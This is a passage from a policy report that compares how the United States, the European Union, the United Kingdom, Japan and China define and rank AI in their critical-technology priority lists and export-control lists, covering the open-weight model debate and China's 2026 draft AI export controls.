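The 14 areas on the list also differ in priority. Breaking Defense divided the technologies in the strategy into four tiers, and AI appears in three of them. It is one of the three top military priorities, one of the "key enabling technologies" and, in the form of artificial general intelligence, one of the technologies that might transform security in the long term. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but the White House does not define it or include it among the 12 subfields. Within the top tier, the strategy calls for "clear technological superiority" undersea and in space but only "competitive advantage" in AI and autonomy. The White House attributed the three priorities to the 2025 National Security Strategy, but Breaking Defense found that the earlier document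 mentioned them alongside other technologies without clearly ranking them first.

OSTP and the National Security Council are supposed to coordinate strategies or plans for the listed technologies, explaining how the United States can advance in each area and how competitors might respond. There is no timetable, and the White House does not appear to have published such a plan for AI yet. On 29 September it announced an AI executive order and an accord with industry, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. At the event, the vice president emphasised cooperation with AI companies over regulation. The accord is an agreement with companies rather than a plan for federal research, so the promised AI plan is probably still to come. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) had also promised a separate National AI Research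 and Development Strategic Plan, which could overlap with it.

### The dispute over open-weight models

The day after the White House released the strategy, Tucker (2026), in *What Trump’s tech strategy means for the military*, called its failure to mention open-weight models a "glaring omission". According to The Next Web, Tucker argued that the strategy favoured a few well-connected companies and their energy-intensive approach to AI over the cheaper alternatives that researchers increasingly prefer.

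Critics consider the omission of open-weight models a mistake mainly because of competition with China. Tucker cited Michael Schiffer of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, who had written that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Developers had made more than 200,000 derivative models based on the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. If much of the world builds on Chinese models, the argument goes, American export controls cannot by themselves keep the United States in the lead. But Schiffer's essay was about American technology policy in general, and it appeared the day before news of the strategy and did not mention it. The essay supports the case for open-weight models but does not show that leaving them off this list will have any effect.

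The strategy's list has no entry for either open-weight or closed models. The White House wrote that the subfields "illustrate" the scope of each area and "are not meant to be comprehensive". An open-weight language model is a foundation model, so research on it already falls within the AI area. Publishing a model's weights is a decision about how to release it, and the list mostly describes technologies and their uses. The 2022 and 2024 editions did not mention open weights either.

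This reply is mostly convincing, but it does not fully answer the criticism. Officials were very specific elsewhere, as in the new entry for "hardened operating systems for consumer use", so they could have named, for instance, research on small models that run without a network connection, or on making published models harder to misuse. A military unit without a connection needs the model's weights on its own hardware. An open-weight model is an easy way to get them, though a company could also license a closed model for this purpose.

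The administration's other policies make hostility to open models an unlikely explanation. The 2025 AI Action Plan made encouraging open-source and open-weight AI a priority, which Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, welcomed in VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority*. In June 2026 the president told national security agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technologies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

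Two weeks before the strategy came out, officials also exempted American open-weight models from a new system of voluntary testing, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave more details in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models", 2026), citing unnamed people who had spoken to American media. Developers would submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities to the government before release. Open-weight models would be exempt at first, but the government might review them later if their abilities improved sharply.

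The administration is less settled on that last condition. In July a senior official left open further action on open-source models because of concerns about China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). But in August National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). These positions are compatible if the aim is to promote American open models while restricting Chinese ones, but the White House has not stated that aim in a published policy.

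Companies are also divided over open-weight models. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had pressed for tighter scrutiny of open-weight models. Commercial interests explain part of this disagreement, since the letter's signatories have a stake in open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. There is also a real difficulty, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after publishing a model's weights cannot withdraw them.

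The dispute was still unresolved in October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House had not released the testing framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. The promised AI plan would be the natural place for officials to say whether they want agencies to support open-weight research.

### The CHIPS Act and Pentagon lists

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 divides AI differently from the White House. It sets out ten "key technology focus areas" for the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university research outside medicine. One area covers AI, machine learning and autonomy, and another covers robotics, automation and advanced manufacturing. Congress grouped autonomy with AI four years before the White House did, but kept robotics separate. The Act also puts semiconductors and high-performance computing in one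 area, while the White House lists them separately.

The Pentagon had made a similar choice in 2022, when its own list of 14 critical technology areas included "trusted AI and autonomy". When Emil Michael cut the list to six in November 2025, that entry became "applied artificial intelligence". The other five were biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying forces under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, directed energy, and hypersonics. The new name emphasized using AI over developing it, which suits a department that buys much of its AI from private companies.

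The White House and Pentagon lists have also diverged since 2022, when one closely followed the other. Contested logistics is one of the Pentagon's six areas but is not on the White House's 2026 CET list. Semiconductors are on the CET list and in the CHIPS Act but are not among the Pentagon's areas, so a company that designs AI chips works in a critical technology according to the White House and Congress, but not according to the Pentagon's list.

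## How the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan list AI

The White House has named more parts of AI in each edition of its list, but the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan have not. Two of the four lines in the EU's AI entry describe computing infrastructure, and the British entry consists only of the words "artificial intelligence". Japan has several lists, which group AI with different technologies depending on the policy each one serves.

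### The European Union: computing as AI

The EU's list accompanies the *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023). EU recommendations are not binding, and the European Commission wrote that listing a technology did not yet mean the Commission would use any particular measure to promote or protect it. The list names technologies to study, which makes it a priority list in the broad sense.

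The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas* (2023) gives examples for each of the ten areas. For AI they are:

- high-performance computing
- cloud and edge computing
- data analytics technologies
- computer vision, language processing and object recognition

Only the last line describes what most people would call AI. It lists three tasks, though researchers normally treat object recognition as part of computer vision. The first two lines describe machines and services that can run AI but also almost anything else. Under a literal reading, a supercomputer that forecasts the weather with physics equations is an AI technology, and so is a cloud service that stores payroll records. The processors inside both belong to a different area, advanced semiconductors.

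The Commission did not explain this grouping. One likely reason is that the list has no separate area for computing, so supercomputers and cloud services had to go in another area. Another is that the Recommendation treats "AI (software)" as one of several technologies that together process large amounts of data and produce decisions or predictions from them. The grouping makes sense for studying risks, because developers need enormous computing power to train the largest models, and a foreign supplier could disrupt European AI by cutting off the EU's cloud services. But if officials later based a measure on the annex's meaning of "AI", the measure could apply to much of the computing industry.

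The annex does not mention machine learning, foundation models or generative AI. When it was published, ChatGPT had been public for ten months and EU legislators were negotiating the AI Act, which later set rules for "general-purpose AI models". The omission has little practical effect, since the Commission wrote that its examples are "not exhaustive" and chatbots clearly fall under one of them, language processing. Image generators fit less easily under computer vision, which usually means interpreting images, not making them.

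"AI-enabled systems" appear separately, under robotics and autonomous systems, together with drones, robots and exoskeletons. The phrase could cover nearly any product that contains AI. Listing these systems separately also splits some technologies between two areas. Software that recognises a vehicle in a video belongs to one of the four areas that the Commission wanted to assess first, while a drone that uses this software belongs to an area with no assessment date. The White House avoided this problem in 2026 by merging AI with autonomous systems, but this made its AI area much more varied.

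### What the EU's risk assessments produced

Under the Commission's guidelines for the joint assessments, officials were to identify the main threats and who posed them, and to study each technology's supply chain, including present and future chokepoints (steps that a few suppliers control). They were also to compare the EU's position with that of others and consider companies' views, without singling out any country. They could limit an assessment to part of a technology area. For AI, this would have meant deciding whether to worry most about supercomputers, cloud services or the models themselves.

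The Recommendation provided that the final document would be "classified appropriately", and the European Commission does not seem to have released a public version, so outsiders cannot see the conclusions. *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), a policy paper that the Commission issued jointly with the EU's foreign policy chief that December, reported that the assessments of AI, quantum technologies, semiconductors and biotechnology were complete. The Commission promised to update and deepen them and to add new ones.

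The assessments may have influenced one visible decision. In January 2025 the Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments outside the EU in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies, according to *European economic security*, an overview by the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. The Commission left out biotechnology, the remaining area of the original four. Officials may have judged it less urgent after assessing it. They may also have been following the United States, whose rules on outbound investment cover the same three fields.

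The December 2025 paper, sometimes called the EU's economic security doctrine, deals with six kinds of risk instead of a list of technologies, including dependence on foreign suppliers, harmful foreign investment and the loss of sensitive data. CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted the paper's heavy focus on calculating risk and building resilience in *Unveiling the European Union's Major Economic Security Update*. One of the six areas is leadership in critical technologies, but the Commission's worked example there is quantum technology, and AI comes up elsewhere. The Commission includes companies that hold AI models among the businesses that might give a foreign owner access to sensitive information. It also gives reliance on a single cloud provider as an example of a dependency that could disrupt many sectors at once. The parts of the 2023 AI entry therefore pose different problems, since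 Europe might want to keep its models out of foreign hands but mostly needs more suppliers of cloud services.

The list does not appear to have changed. The Commission called it a "living document" that it could amend as technology developed, but the European Parliament (2026) still cited the October 2023 Recommendation in a text it adopted this year. In June the Council adopted new investment screening rules with a category of "hyper-critical technologies", so the EU now has a second official term for highly important technologies.

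### The United Kingdom's undivided entry

AI is one of the five critical technologies in the British framework of 2023, and the Labour government kept the entry unchanged in April 2025. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, still lists the five on a page it updated in July 2026. The page uses the older name "future telecommunications" and repeats the 2023 aim of making Britain a "science and technology superpower by 2030". Derby wrote that the 2025 version was framed significantly differently. It serves as a tool for the government's other strategies and has no particular end date. Judging by UKRI's page, the change seems to have had little effect on how the funder describes its priorities.

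When a list names AI without dividing it into subfields, officials have to decide questions that are partly settled in other countries' lists. They must decide whether a new supercomputer counts as an investment in AI, as it would under the EU's annex, or in computing, which is not one of the framework's five technologies. They must also decide whether AI that designs proteins belongs under AI or engineering biology, and how much money should go to applications rather than basic methods or safety. A funder with £100 million for AI could spend all of it on computers, on medical imaging or on interpretability and still follow the framework.

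The framework's structure makes these choices harder. The UK government describes ten "levers" for developing technology, such as procurement, research infrastructure, skills and regulation. Each lever concerns a different side of AI. Procurement involves finished products, infrastructure involves computers and data, and regulation involves how systems behave in use. Each lever had a lead department in 2023, but Derby found none in the 2025 version. The science minister, Lord Vallance, had suggested that each lever should be a matter for the government as a whole. Having no lead departments may encourage departments to work together, but it also means no one in particular has to decide what "AI" includes.

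A short entry also has advantages. The British entry covered AI agents from the start, while the White House had to rewrite its subfields to include them. A single entry also keeps weaker parts of the field from being left off the list, though it gives them no particular claim to support. A British interpretability researcher can say only that AI is a priority, while an American colleague can point to a subfield with that name. Nor does a single entry show changes of policy. Anyone can see that the White House dropped "synthetic data" in 2026, but a British government could move all its AI money from safety to robotics without changing its list.

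The UK government's Digital and Technologies Sector Plan of 2025, part of its industrial strategy, lists AI as one of its "frontier technologies" without dividing it further. The plan added cyber security to the list, so protecting model weights from theft could now come under either AI or cyber security. The government defines AI more precisely for investment screening.

### Japan's legal definition

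Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 created a legal category called "specified critical technologies". Japan's Cabinet Office, in *経済安全保障上の重要技術領域について* (2025) ("On critical technology areas for economic security"), explains the definition. The technology must be advanced and potentially important to people's lives and the economy in the future. In addition, at least one of the following must be capable of endangering the nation and its people:

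- outsiders misuse the technology itself
- outsiders misuse information used in its research and development
- Japan relies on outsiders for goods or services that use the technology, and their actions interrupt the supply

Advanced AI could meet all three conditions. A hostile government might use a Japanese model to plan cyberattacks, or steal the data and methods used to build it. Japanese hospitals might come to depend on a foreign AI service that its owner could switch off. A technology needs to meet only one condition, so the definition also covers harmless technologies that Japan cannot safely rely on importing.

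The Act requires the government to support research on technologies in this category with information, funding and training. It does not use the category to forbid exports, so in practice the category works like a priority list rather than a control list. Unusually for such a list, the law sets the test for entry.

The Japanese Act does not name any technologies. In its guidelines of September 2022, the government explained that it would be inappropriate to designate individual technologies in advance, because digital tools were speeding up development and an important new technology could appear suddenly. The guidelines listed 20 broad areas in which to commission studies, including "AI and machine learning". Advanced computing, semiconductors, data science, robotics and cybersecurity were separate areas, so Japan did not class supercomputers as AI, whereas the EU would.

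### How Japan chooses what to fund

Japan's main programme for specified critical technologies is the K Program (Key and Advanced Technology R&D through Cross Community Collaboration Program). Ministers choose what it supports through two government councils, one for economic security and one for innovation strategy, which jointly adopt a "research and development vision" listing the eligible technologies. According to the Cabinet Office's *経済安全保障重要技術育成プログラム研究開発ビジョン（第二次）（一部改定案）* (2025) ("Second research and development vision, draft partial revision"), the preparations involved a council of outside experts, with ministries as observers. Officials also drew on existing national strategies and a trial analysis of important research fields.

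The first vision, in September 2022, listed 27 technologies. The second added 23 in August 2023, and a revision in March 2025 added a group of techniques for producing fertiliser and using less of it, bringing the total to 51. The Cabinet Office's *経済安全保障重要技術育成プログラムに係る研究開発ビジョン（第一次）* ("First research and development vision") describes how officials combined frontier technologies, such as AI, quantum technology and robotics, with the settings where people would use them, including the oceans, space and cyberspace.

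As a result, AI appears mostly as a component of other technologies. Only one of the 51 technologies has AI in its name, the "knowledge and technology" for AI security, which dates from the first vision. AI security usually means protecting AI systems from attack, though it can also mean using AI for defence. It is listed alongside cyber defence and technology for detecting malicious functions hidden in hardware and software.

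Other items depend on AI without mentioning it. The 2023 additions included technology for analysing disinformation. Jiji Press reported in *経済安保強化へ23技術追加 AIによる偽情報検知も* (2023) ("23 technologies added to strengthen economic security, including AI detection of false information") that the government had in mind AI that could pick out false information from huge quantities of material. The government also expected AI to help detect cyberattacks. The first list also included the autonomous control of small drones, which would come under AI on the 2026 American list.

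The K Program does not list foundation models, which is consistent with its first vision. That vision gave priority to technologies in which the market would invest too little, and it required the programme to supplement existing schemes instead of duplicating them. Companies around the world were already spending heavily on large models. The prominence of AI security therefore shows that officials saw a gap this programme could fill, not that Japan cares more about it than about other AI research.

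### The K Program's budget

The first funding came before the Act. The Ministry of Education's *経済安全保障重要技術育成プログラム（ビジョン実現型）* (2021) ("Programme for developing critical technologies for economic security") set out a draft supplementary budget of ¥250 billion for fiscal year 2021, split equally between that ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. A supplementary budget in fiscal 2022 added the same amount. The money goes into a fund that can pay for research over several years, which the Ministry of Education considered necessary for fields that move as quickly as AI and quantum technology. Projects last about five years, and the government hopes to see the results in use within about ten.

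By September 2024 the programme had supported 42 research concepts, according to *我が国の経済安全保障政策における技術振興と技術管理のジレンマ* (2024) ("The dilemma between promoting and controlling technology in Japan's economic security policy"), an article in a Japanese journal on export controls. The budget is modest when spread across 51 technologies, from ship design to blood-clotting products. AI's share is probably small, so the total is a poor guide to what Japan spends on AI.

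Participants also receive help turning research into products. The Cabinet Office organises project councils whose members can share sensitive information under a duty of confidentiality. This could matter as much as the money for AI security, because researchers need to know the weaknesses of the real systems they want to defend, and the owners will not want to publish those weaknesses.

### Japan's new lists of 2025 and 2026

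By late 2025 the Japanese government wanted a more definite list. Cabinet Office slides from 28 October 2025 describe a planned list of critical technology areas for economic security, which would guide how the government promotes technologies and protects them from leaks. The Cabinet Secretariat's *第５・６回官民技術協力に関する検討会合資料* (2025) ("Materials for the fifth and sixth meetings on public-private technology cooperation") shows that officials took the plan to an expert panel the next day. In the meantime they were using the 20 areas from 2022, which the government had intended only as a guide for studies.

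The government then adopted two other lists before finishing this one. The first is part of the Seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan of March 2026, which covers the five years to March 2031. In it the Cabinet Office lists 17 "emerging and foundational" technology areas and designates six of them as "national strategic" areas, which receive additional support. The six are AI and advanced robotics, quantum technology, semiconductors and communications, biotechnology and health care, fusion energy, and space. Officials chose them for their economic and social promise, their novelty and Japan's existing or potential strength.

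The AI entry has the same wording at both levels and differs considerably from the American and European ones. It lists programs needed to run the computers that machine learning requires, machine-learning algorithm programs that use AI models, programs that support machine learning, and core technologies for AI robots. These are mostly kinds of software. The entry does not mention language, vision or any other task, or distinguish large models from small ones.

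The plan's tax measures may explain the wording, because a tax official can more easily check whether a company has written a program that supports machine learning than whether its work counts as "next-generation AI". Companies that do research in strategically important areas will get a new category of tax credit with its own rate and ceiling, and they can carry unused credit forward for three years. Joint work with certain leading research centres earns a higher rate. However, the Cabinet Office wrote that it would examine which technologies each policy tool should cover, so working in a listed area does not guarantee a company the credit.

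The other list is in the Cabinet Secretariat's *日本成長戦略* (2026) ("Japan Growth Strategy"), published on 21 July. Like the Basic Plan's list, it has 17 entries, but they are industries in which the government wants to increase investment. The first entry pairs AI with semiconductors instead of robotics, although robots are still central to it. It has three parts: "physical AI", which acts in the physical world, mainly through robots; semiconductors for such systems; and "vertical AI", which serves a particular industry such as health care or finance.

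The government set a target for each part. It wants Japanese companies to hold more than 30% of the world market for AI robots by 2040, a share worth ¥20 trillion, and to win at least ¥5 trillion of the world market for vertical AI by 2030. It wants sales of semiconductors made in Japan to reach ¥40 trillion by 2040. In the strategy, the government argues that Japan has unusually good data from its factories, hospitals and logistics companies, which foreign developers of general models lack, and warns that relying too much on foreign AI would send Japanese data and money abroad. Foundation models appear only as part of the plan for robots, which suggests that the government decided not to compete directly with the American and Chinese companies that lead in general-purpose models.

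Safety work is a supporting measure in this strategy. The government promises to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute and act against disinformation. It places both measures under vertical AI and sets no market target for either.

The K Program may also change. Under the Basic Plan, officials are to consider a successor in light of the programme's mid-term evaluation, and Hamamoto (2026) notes in *Japan's K Program Under Review* that two government documents in July discussed its future. In June parliament amended the 2022 Act. The Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* (2026) ("Deliberations on the bill to amend the Economic Security Promotion Act") lists increasingly sophisticated AI-enabled cyberattacks among the main topics of debate. Legislators discussed AI there as a threat to Japanese infrastructure, while the growth strategy a month later treated it chiefly as an industry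 to expand.

### The AI entries compared

| List | What it names under AI | Computing infrastructure | AI safety or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, ten areas (2023) | High-performance, cloud and edge computing; data analytics; computer vision, language processing and object recognition | Part of the AI entry | Not named |
| UK, five technologies (2023, kept in 2025) | "Artificial intelligence" only | Not mentioned, but semiconductors are a separate item | Not named |
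| Japan, 20 study areas (2022) | AI and machine learning | Separate areas for computing, semiconductors and data | Not named, but cybersecurity is a separate area |
| Japan, K Program (2022–2025) | AI security; other items use AI without naming it | Hybrid cloud is a separate item | The only item with AI in its name |
| Japan, national strategic areas (2026) | Machine-learning software and AI robots | Includes software to run the computers; semiconductors are separate | Not named |
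| Japan, growth strategy (2026) | Physical AI and vertical AI, in one field with semiconductors | Semiconductors are in the same field; cloud services and data centres are in another | Supporting measures only |

The EU's entry is best suited to finding ways Europe could lose control of its AI or access to it. Those risks can come from supercomputers and cloud providers as well as software, and the entry covers all three. It is much less useful to a research funder, because it barely indicates which kinds of AI Europe would like to develop.

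The British entry mainly signals to researchers, investors and other governments that AI will remain a priority. Its brevity helped it survive a change of government, since Labour ministers could keep it without accepting their predecessors' views on what AI was for. It would not work as the basis for a legal duty, and the government has not tried to use it that way.

In Japan, how each list describes AI depends on what the list is used to fund. The K Program is meant to fill gaps, so it names a neglected problem. The Basic Plan names kinds of software that can qualify for a tax credit, and the growth strategy names markets that ministers hope Japanese companies can win. A company that makes AI for hospitals is central to the growth strategy but has no obvious place among the K Program's 51 technologies, so it needs to know which list a given grant or tax break relies on.

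## How China lists the AI it wants to build and the AI it restricts for export

China names AI in two documents. The Five-Year Plan is a priority list of what the state wants ministries, provinces and researchers to develop. The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export is a control list that companies are legally required to follow. AI has been first among the plan's frontier technologies since 2021. The catalogue covered little AI before October 2026, when officials proposed adding 23 AI technologies.

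### AI in the Five-Year Plans

The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, set out seven frontier fields of science and technology. CSET's *Tech-Related Chinese National Strategies*, a guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives them as AI, quantum technology, semiconductors, brain-inspired technology, genetics and biotechnology, clinical medicine, and the exploration of space, the deep earth, the deep sea and the poles. Pekingnology's *Select translations of the 14th FYP (2021-2025) and Objectives through 2035* prints the AI entry in Chinese and English. It has four parts:

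- breakthroughs in basic theory
- specialised chips
- open-source algorithm platforms, such as deep-learning frameworks
- innovation in learning, reasoning and decision-making, images, speech and video, and natural language

Deep-learning frameworks are the software toolkits engineers use to build models. Chinese developers relied heavily on American suppliers for both frameworks and chips, and that dependence is probably a stronger reason for listing them than their novelty. The entry also separates theory, tools and applications, which the American and European lists mostly fail to do.

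China's 15th five-year plan runs from 2026 to 2030. Its science section groups AI with quantum computing, biotechnology and energy, according to AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026). The section calls for high-performance AI chips, software to support them, new model architectures and core algorithms. The Stanford University forum DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that this is the first plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China.

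AI has also spread beyond the plan's science section. Shortly before the plan was adopted, Arcesati, who writes for the German research institute MERICS, expected AI to link policies on industry, energy, data and education, with large bets on robots and brain-computer interfaces. In the same paper, *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati warned that this enthusiasm did not guarantee success.

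The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council (China's cabinet) issued in August 2025, focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials will find progress hard to check because they must first decide what counts as an agent.

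### From the Party's proposals to provincial funds

The Communist Party's Central Committee first draws up detailed guidelines for each plan, building on priorities the leadership has already announced, as Harris (2026) explains in *Plenums and Plans in China*. The State Council then writes a full outline. For the 15th plan, it submitted a draft with 20 major targets to the National People's Congress, the legislature, on 5 March 2026, according to Lexis China's *China Unveils 20 Major Targets in the Draft Outline* (2026). The deputies approved it a week later.

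The Party's 2020 proposals for the 14th plan listed eight frontier fields (Gong 2020, *Eight sci-tech areas become focus of CPC's proposals for China's future*). The government's outline had seven, since it combined aerospace with deep-earth and deep-sea exploration. It also replaced crop and animal breeding with a broader field of genetics and biotechnology. AI, quantum information and integrated circuits kept the first three places, so the Party leadership had settled AI's rank before the government wrote its version. Gong notes that AI had not been a field of its own in the 2006 plan.

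Ministries turn the outline into narrower plans of their own, and they do not always wait for the formal text. One example, which CSET has translated, is the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Eight bodies issued it together, including the industry ministry, the internet regulator, the planning commission and the agency that supervises state-owned companies. They finished it on 25 December 2025, more than two months before the legislature approved the new plan.

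Provinces write their own five-year plans, mostly focused on the fields in the national plan, and many run funds that invest in those fields. The central government also has funds, including an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan that began in January 2025. This system moves money quickly but encourages provinces to build the same industries. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to build industries in AI, computing power and new energy vehicles.

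### The export catalogue

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly maintain the catalogue. They first published it in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025, according to the Shanghai government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). The July 2025 edition, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), lists 23 prohibited and 109 restricted items. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones at all.

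The ministries' criteria for the two parts are nearly identical. Both begin with national security, the public interest and public morality, so an exporter cannot tell from the criteria alone which part a new technology would fall under. The two parts cover much more than military technology, including silkworm breeding, the making of Xuan paper for calligraphy, satellite encryption and rare-earth processing. American controls traditionally focused on technologies that would help an enemy's armed forces, whereas many Chinese entries protect a commercial or cultural advantage. The ministries' announcement of July 2025 makes clear that dual-use technologies belong under a separate export control system.

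"Technology export" has a broad meaning in Chinese law. *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, says the term covers assigning or licensing patents, passing on technical secrets and providing technical services, whether through trade, investment or cooperation. Selling a company can therefore count as a technology export. Exporters of technologies in neither part of the export list only have to register their contracts with the ministry.

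For a restricted technology, the exporter applies to MOFCOM, which examines the request with the science ministry and has 30 working days to decide. If they approve it, MOFCOM issues a letter of intent. The exporter may begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer and sign a contract only after receiving this letter, so the government can refuse a deal before the parties have agreed a price. MOFCOM checks the signed contract within 15 working days and issues the licence, and the contract takes effect on the date the licence is issued.

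The July 2025 edition has no AI item in its prohibited part. Its restricted part has several that involve AI:

| Restricted item | What it covers that involves AI |
|---|---|
| Information processing | AI interactive interfaces, speech recognition and speech synthesis for Chinese and minority languages; machine translation from Chinese above a set quality score; automated exam marking; personalised recommendation |
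| Information countermeasures | Finding software vulnerabilities; compiling and injecting malicious code |
| Drones | Autonomous navigation, path planning and obstacle avoidance |
| Robots | Autonomous and semi-autonomous underwater robots |
| General-purpose software | Software for supercomputers that perform at least 97 trillion operations a second |

The entries on AI interfaces and personalised recommendation date from August 2020. The interface entry is limited to technology specialised for Chinese and minority languages, so it may not cover an English-language chatbot. The recommendation entry has no such limit. It describes learning a user's preferences, detecting them in real time, modelling the features of the content, matching content to preferences, and running the system at large scale on massive data.

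The 2023 and 2025 revisions changed little about AI. The 2023 additions included human gene editing, crop hybrids and laser-ranging sensors. In 2025 the ministries added battery and lithium technologies, tightened an entry on the metal gallium and removed traditional building techniques. CSET's translators interpreted the battery additions as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in that field, though the ministries did not give this explanation. Meanwhile, the AI entries became dated. A single AI chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second is ten times as fast as the supercomputer threshold, although chipmakers usually quote such speeds for less precise arithmetic.

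### TikTok and the recommendation entry

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. Later that month the two ministries published their revised catalogue with the recommendation entry. The ministries did not mention TikTok, but Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told state media that ByteDance should consider whether to suspend its talks with buyers. The company promised to follow the new rules.

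TikTok's value depended largely on the software that chooses each user's next video. Handing that software to an American buyer would now count as exporting restricted technology, so ByteDance needed a letter of intent before it could negotiate seriously. Because the ministries had restricted the technology instead of prohibiting it, they could later agree to a deal on terms they liked without changing their catalogue.

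The 2020 sale never happened. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The law also barred the new owner from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, which Chinese law stopped ByteDance from handing over. The Supreme Court upheld the American law in January 2025, but Trump, back in office, repeatedly put off enforcing it. A deal was close that April, but Beijing withheld its approval in response to new American tariffs.

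The two governments reached a framework in September 2025. A Chinese official said the framework included licensing the algorithm, and that the government would review the technology export according to law. When the sale closed in January 2026, a joint venture under mostly American and allied investors took over the American business. ByteDance kept just under 20%, and the venture was to retrain the algorithm on American users' data.

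ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed its use. This was closer to what China's export-control entry made possible than to the separation Congress had wanted. The entry was probably not the only cause, since ByteDance did not want to sell and the American president wanted a settlement, but it gave Beijing a legal reason to take part in the negotiation.

### The October 2026 draft

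On 16 October 2026 the ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. They would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the export of 26. In July, *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), a note by the risk consultancy RANE, had described meetings between Chinese officials and AI companies about licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. Officials were also considering whether to make leaking model technology an offence under the national security law.

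In June, a research team had proposed a broader list of 63 technologies that China could restrict in response to American and allied measures, according to The Star's *China team drafts 'comprehensive' sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026). The team selected them using patent databases and then expert judgement. The ministries described their own draft more defensively. In Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) ("Two ministries plan to prohibit or restrict exports of 40 technologies"), a spokesperson said the ministries had consulted research institutes, industry associations and leading companies, and would drop technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced.

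The main AI provisions are as follows:

| Treatment | AI technologies and transfers |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data; high-performance agents mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work; AI that generates and mutates malicious code |
| Restricted | Leading large models; AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities; design of certain stacked AI chips and memory; voiceprint recognition |
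| Automatic licence | Open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad; chip fabrication abroad; joint research using foreign resources; work on international standards |
| Not covered | Access through apps, websites, online software or programming interfaces; lightweight models on users' devices; technology already public through open-source release or academic papers |

According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), a large model's technology can qualify as restricted if the model was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters (another name for weights), or ranks in the world's top ten on certain assessments. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at half speed, would need about 230 days to reach the compute threshold. Chan (2026),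 in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, named two models that exceed the parameter threshold, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max. The compute and parameter thresholds will become outdated, as the 97-trillion figure did. The top-ten test adjusts automatically as models improve, but the ministries have not named the rankings that count, so a developer cannot be sure whether its model qualifies.

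The ministries distinguish mainly between transferring a technology and selling its use. A Chinese company exports technology if it installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers, but not if the customer uses the model over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, suggested that this could let developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing monitors more sensitive transfers. Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a consultant in Beijing, told Reuters that the approach reflected a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China. MOFCOM called the revision routine and not aimed at any country, according to a Xinhua report published the same evening.

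The treatment of open-source releases is hard to reconcile with this line. Giving the weights of a restricted model to one foreign customer requires an ordinary licence, but publishing them for everyone qualifies for an automatic one, which MOFCOM says it will issue almost as soon as the developer applies. The ministry says it does this to support open-source AI. The control would therefore be weakest for public releases, which nobody can reverse, though officials would at least learn of each one and could later end automatic licensing.

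According to EconoTimes, American limits on chip sales have encouraged some Chinese laboratories to use computers abroad, and researchers have asked whether China's export rules apply to training or running models on foreign-owned servers.

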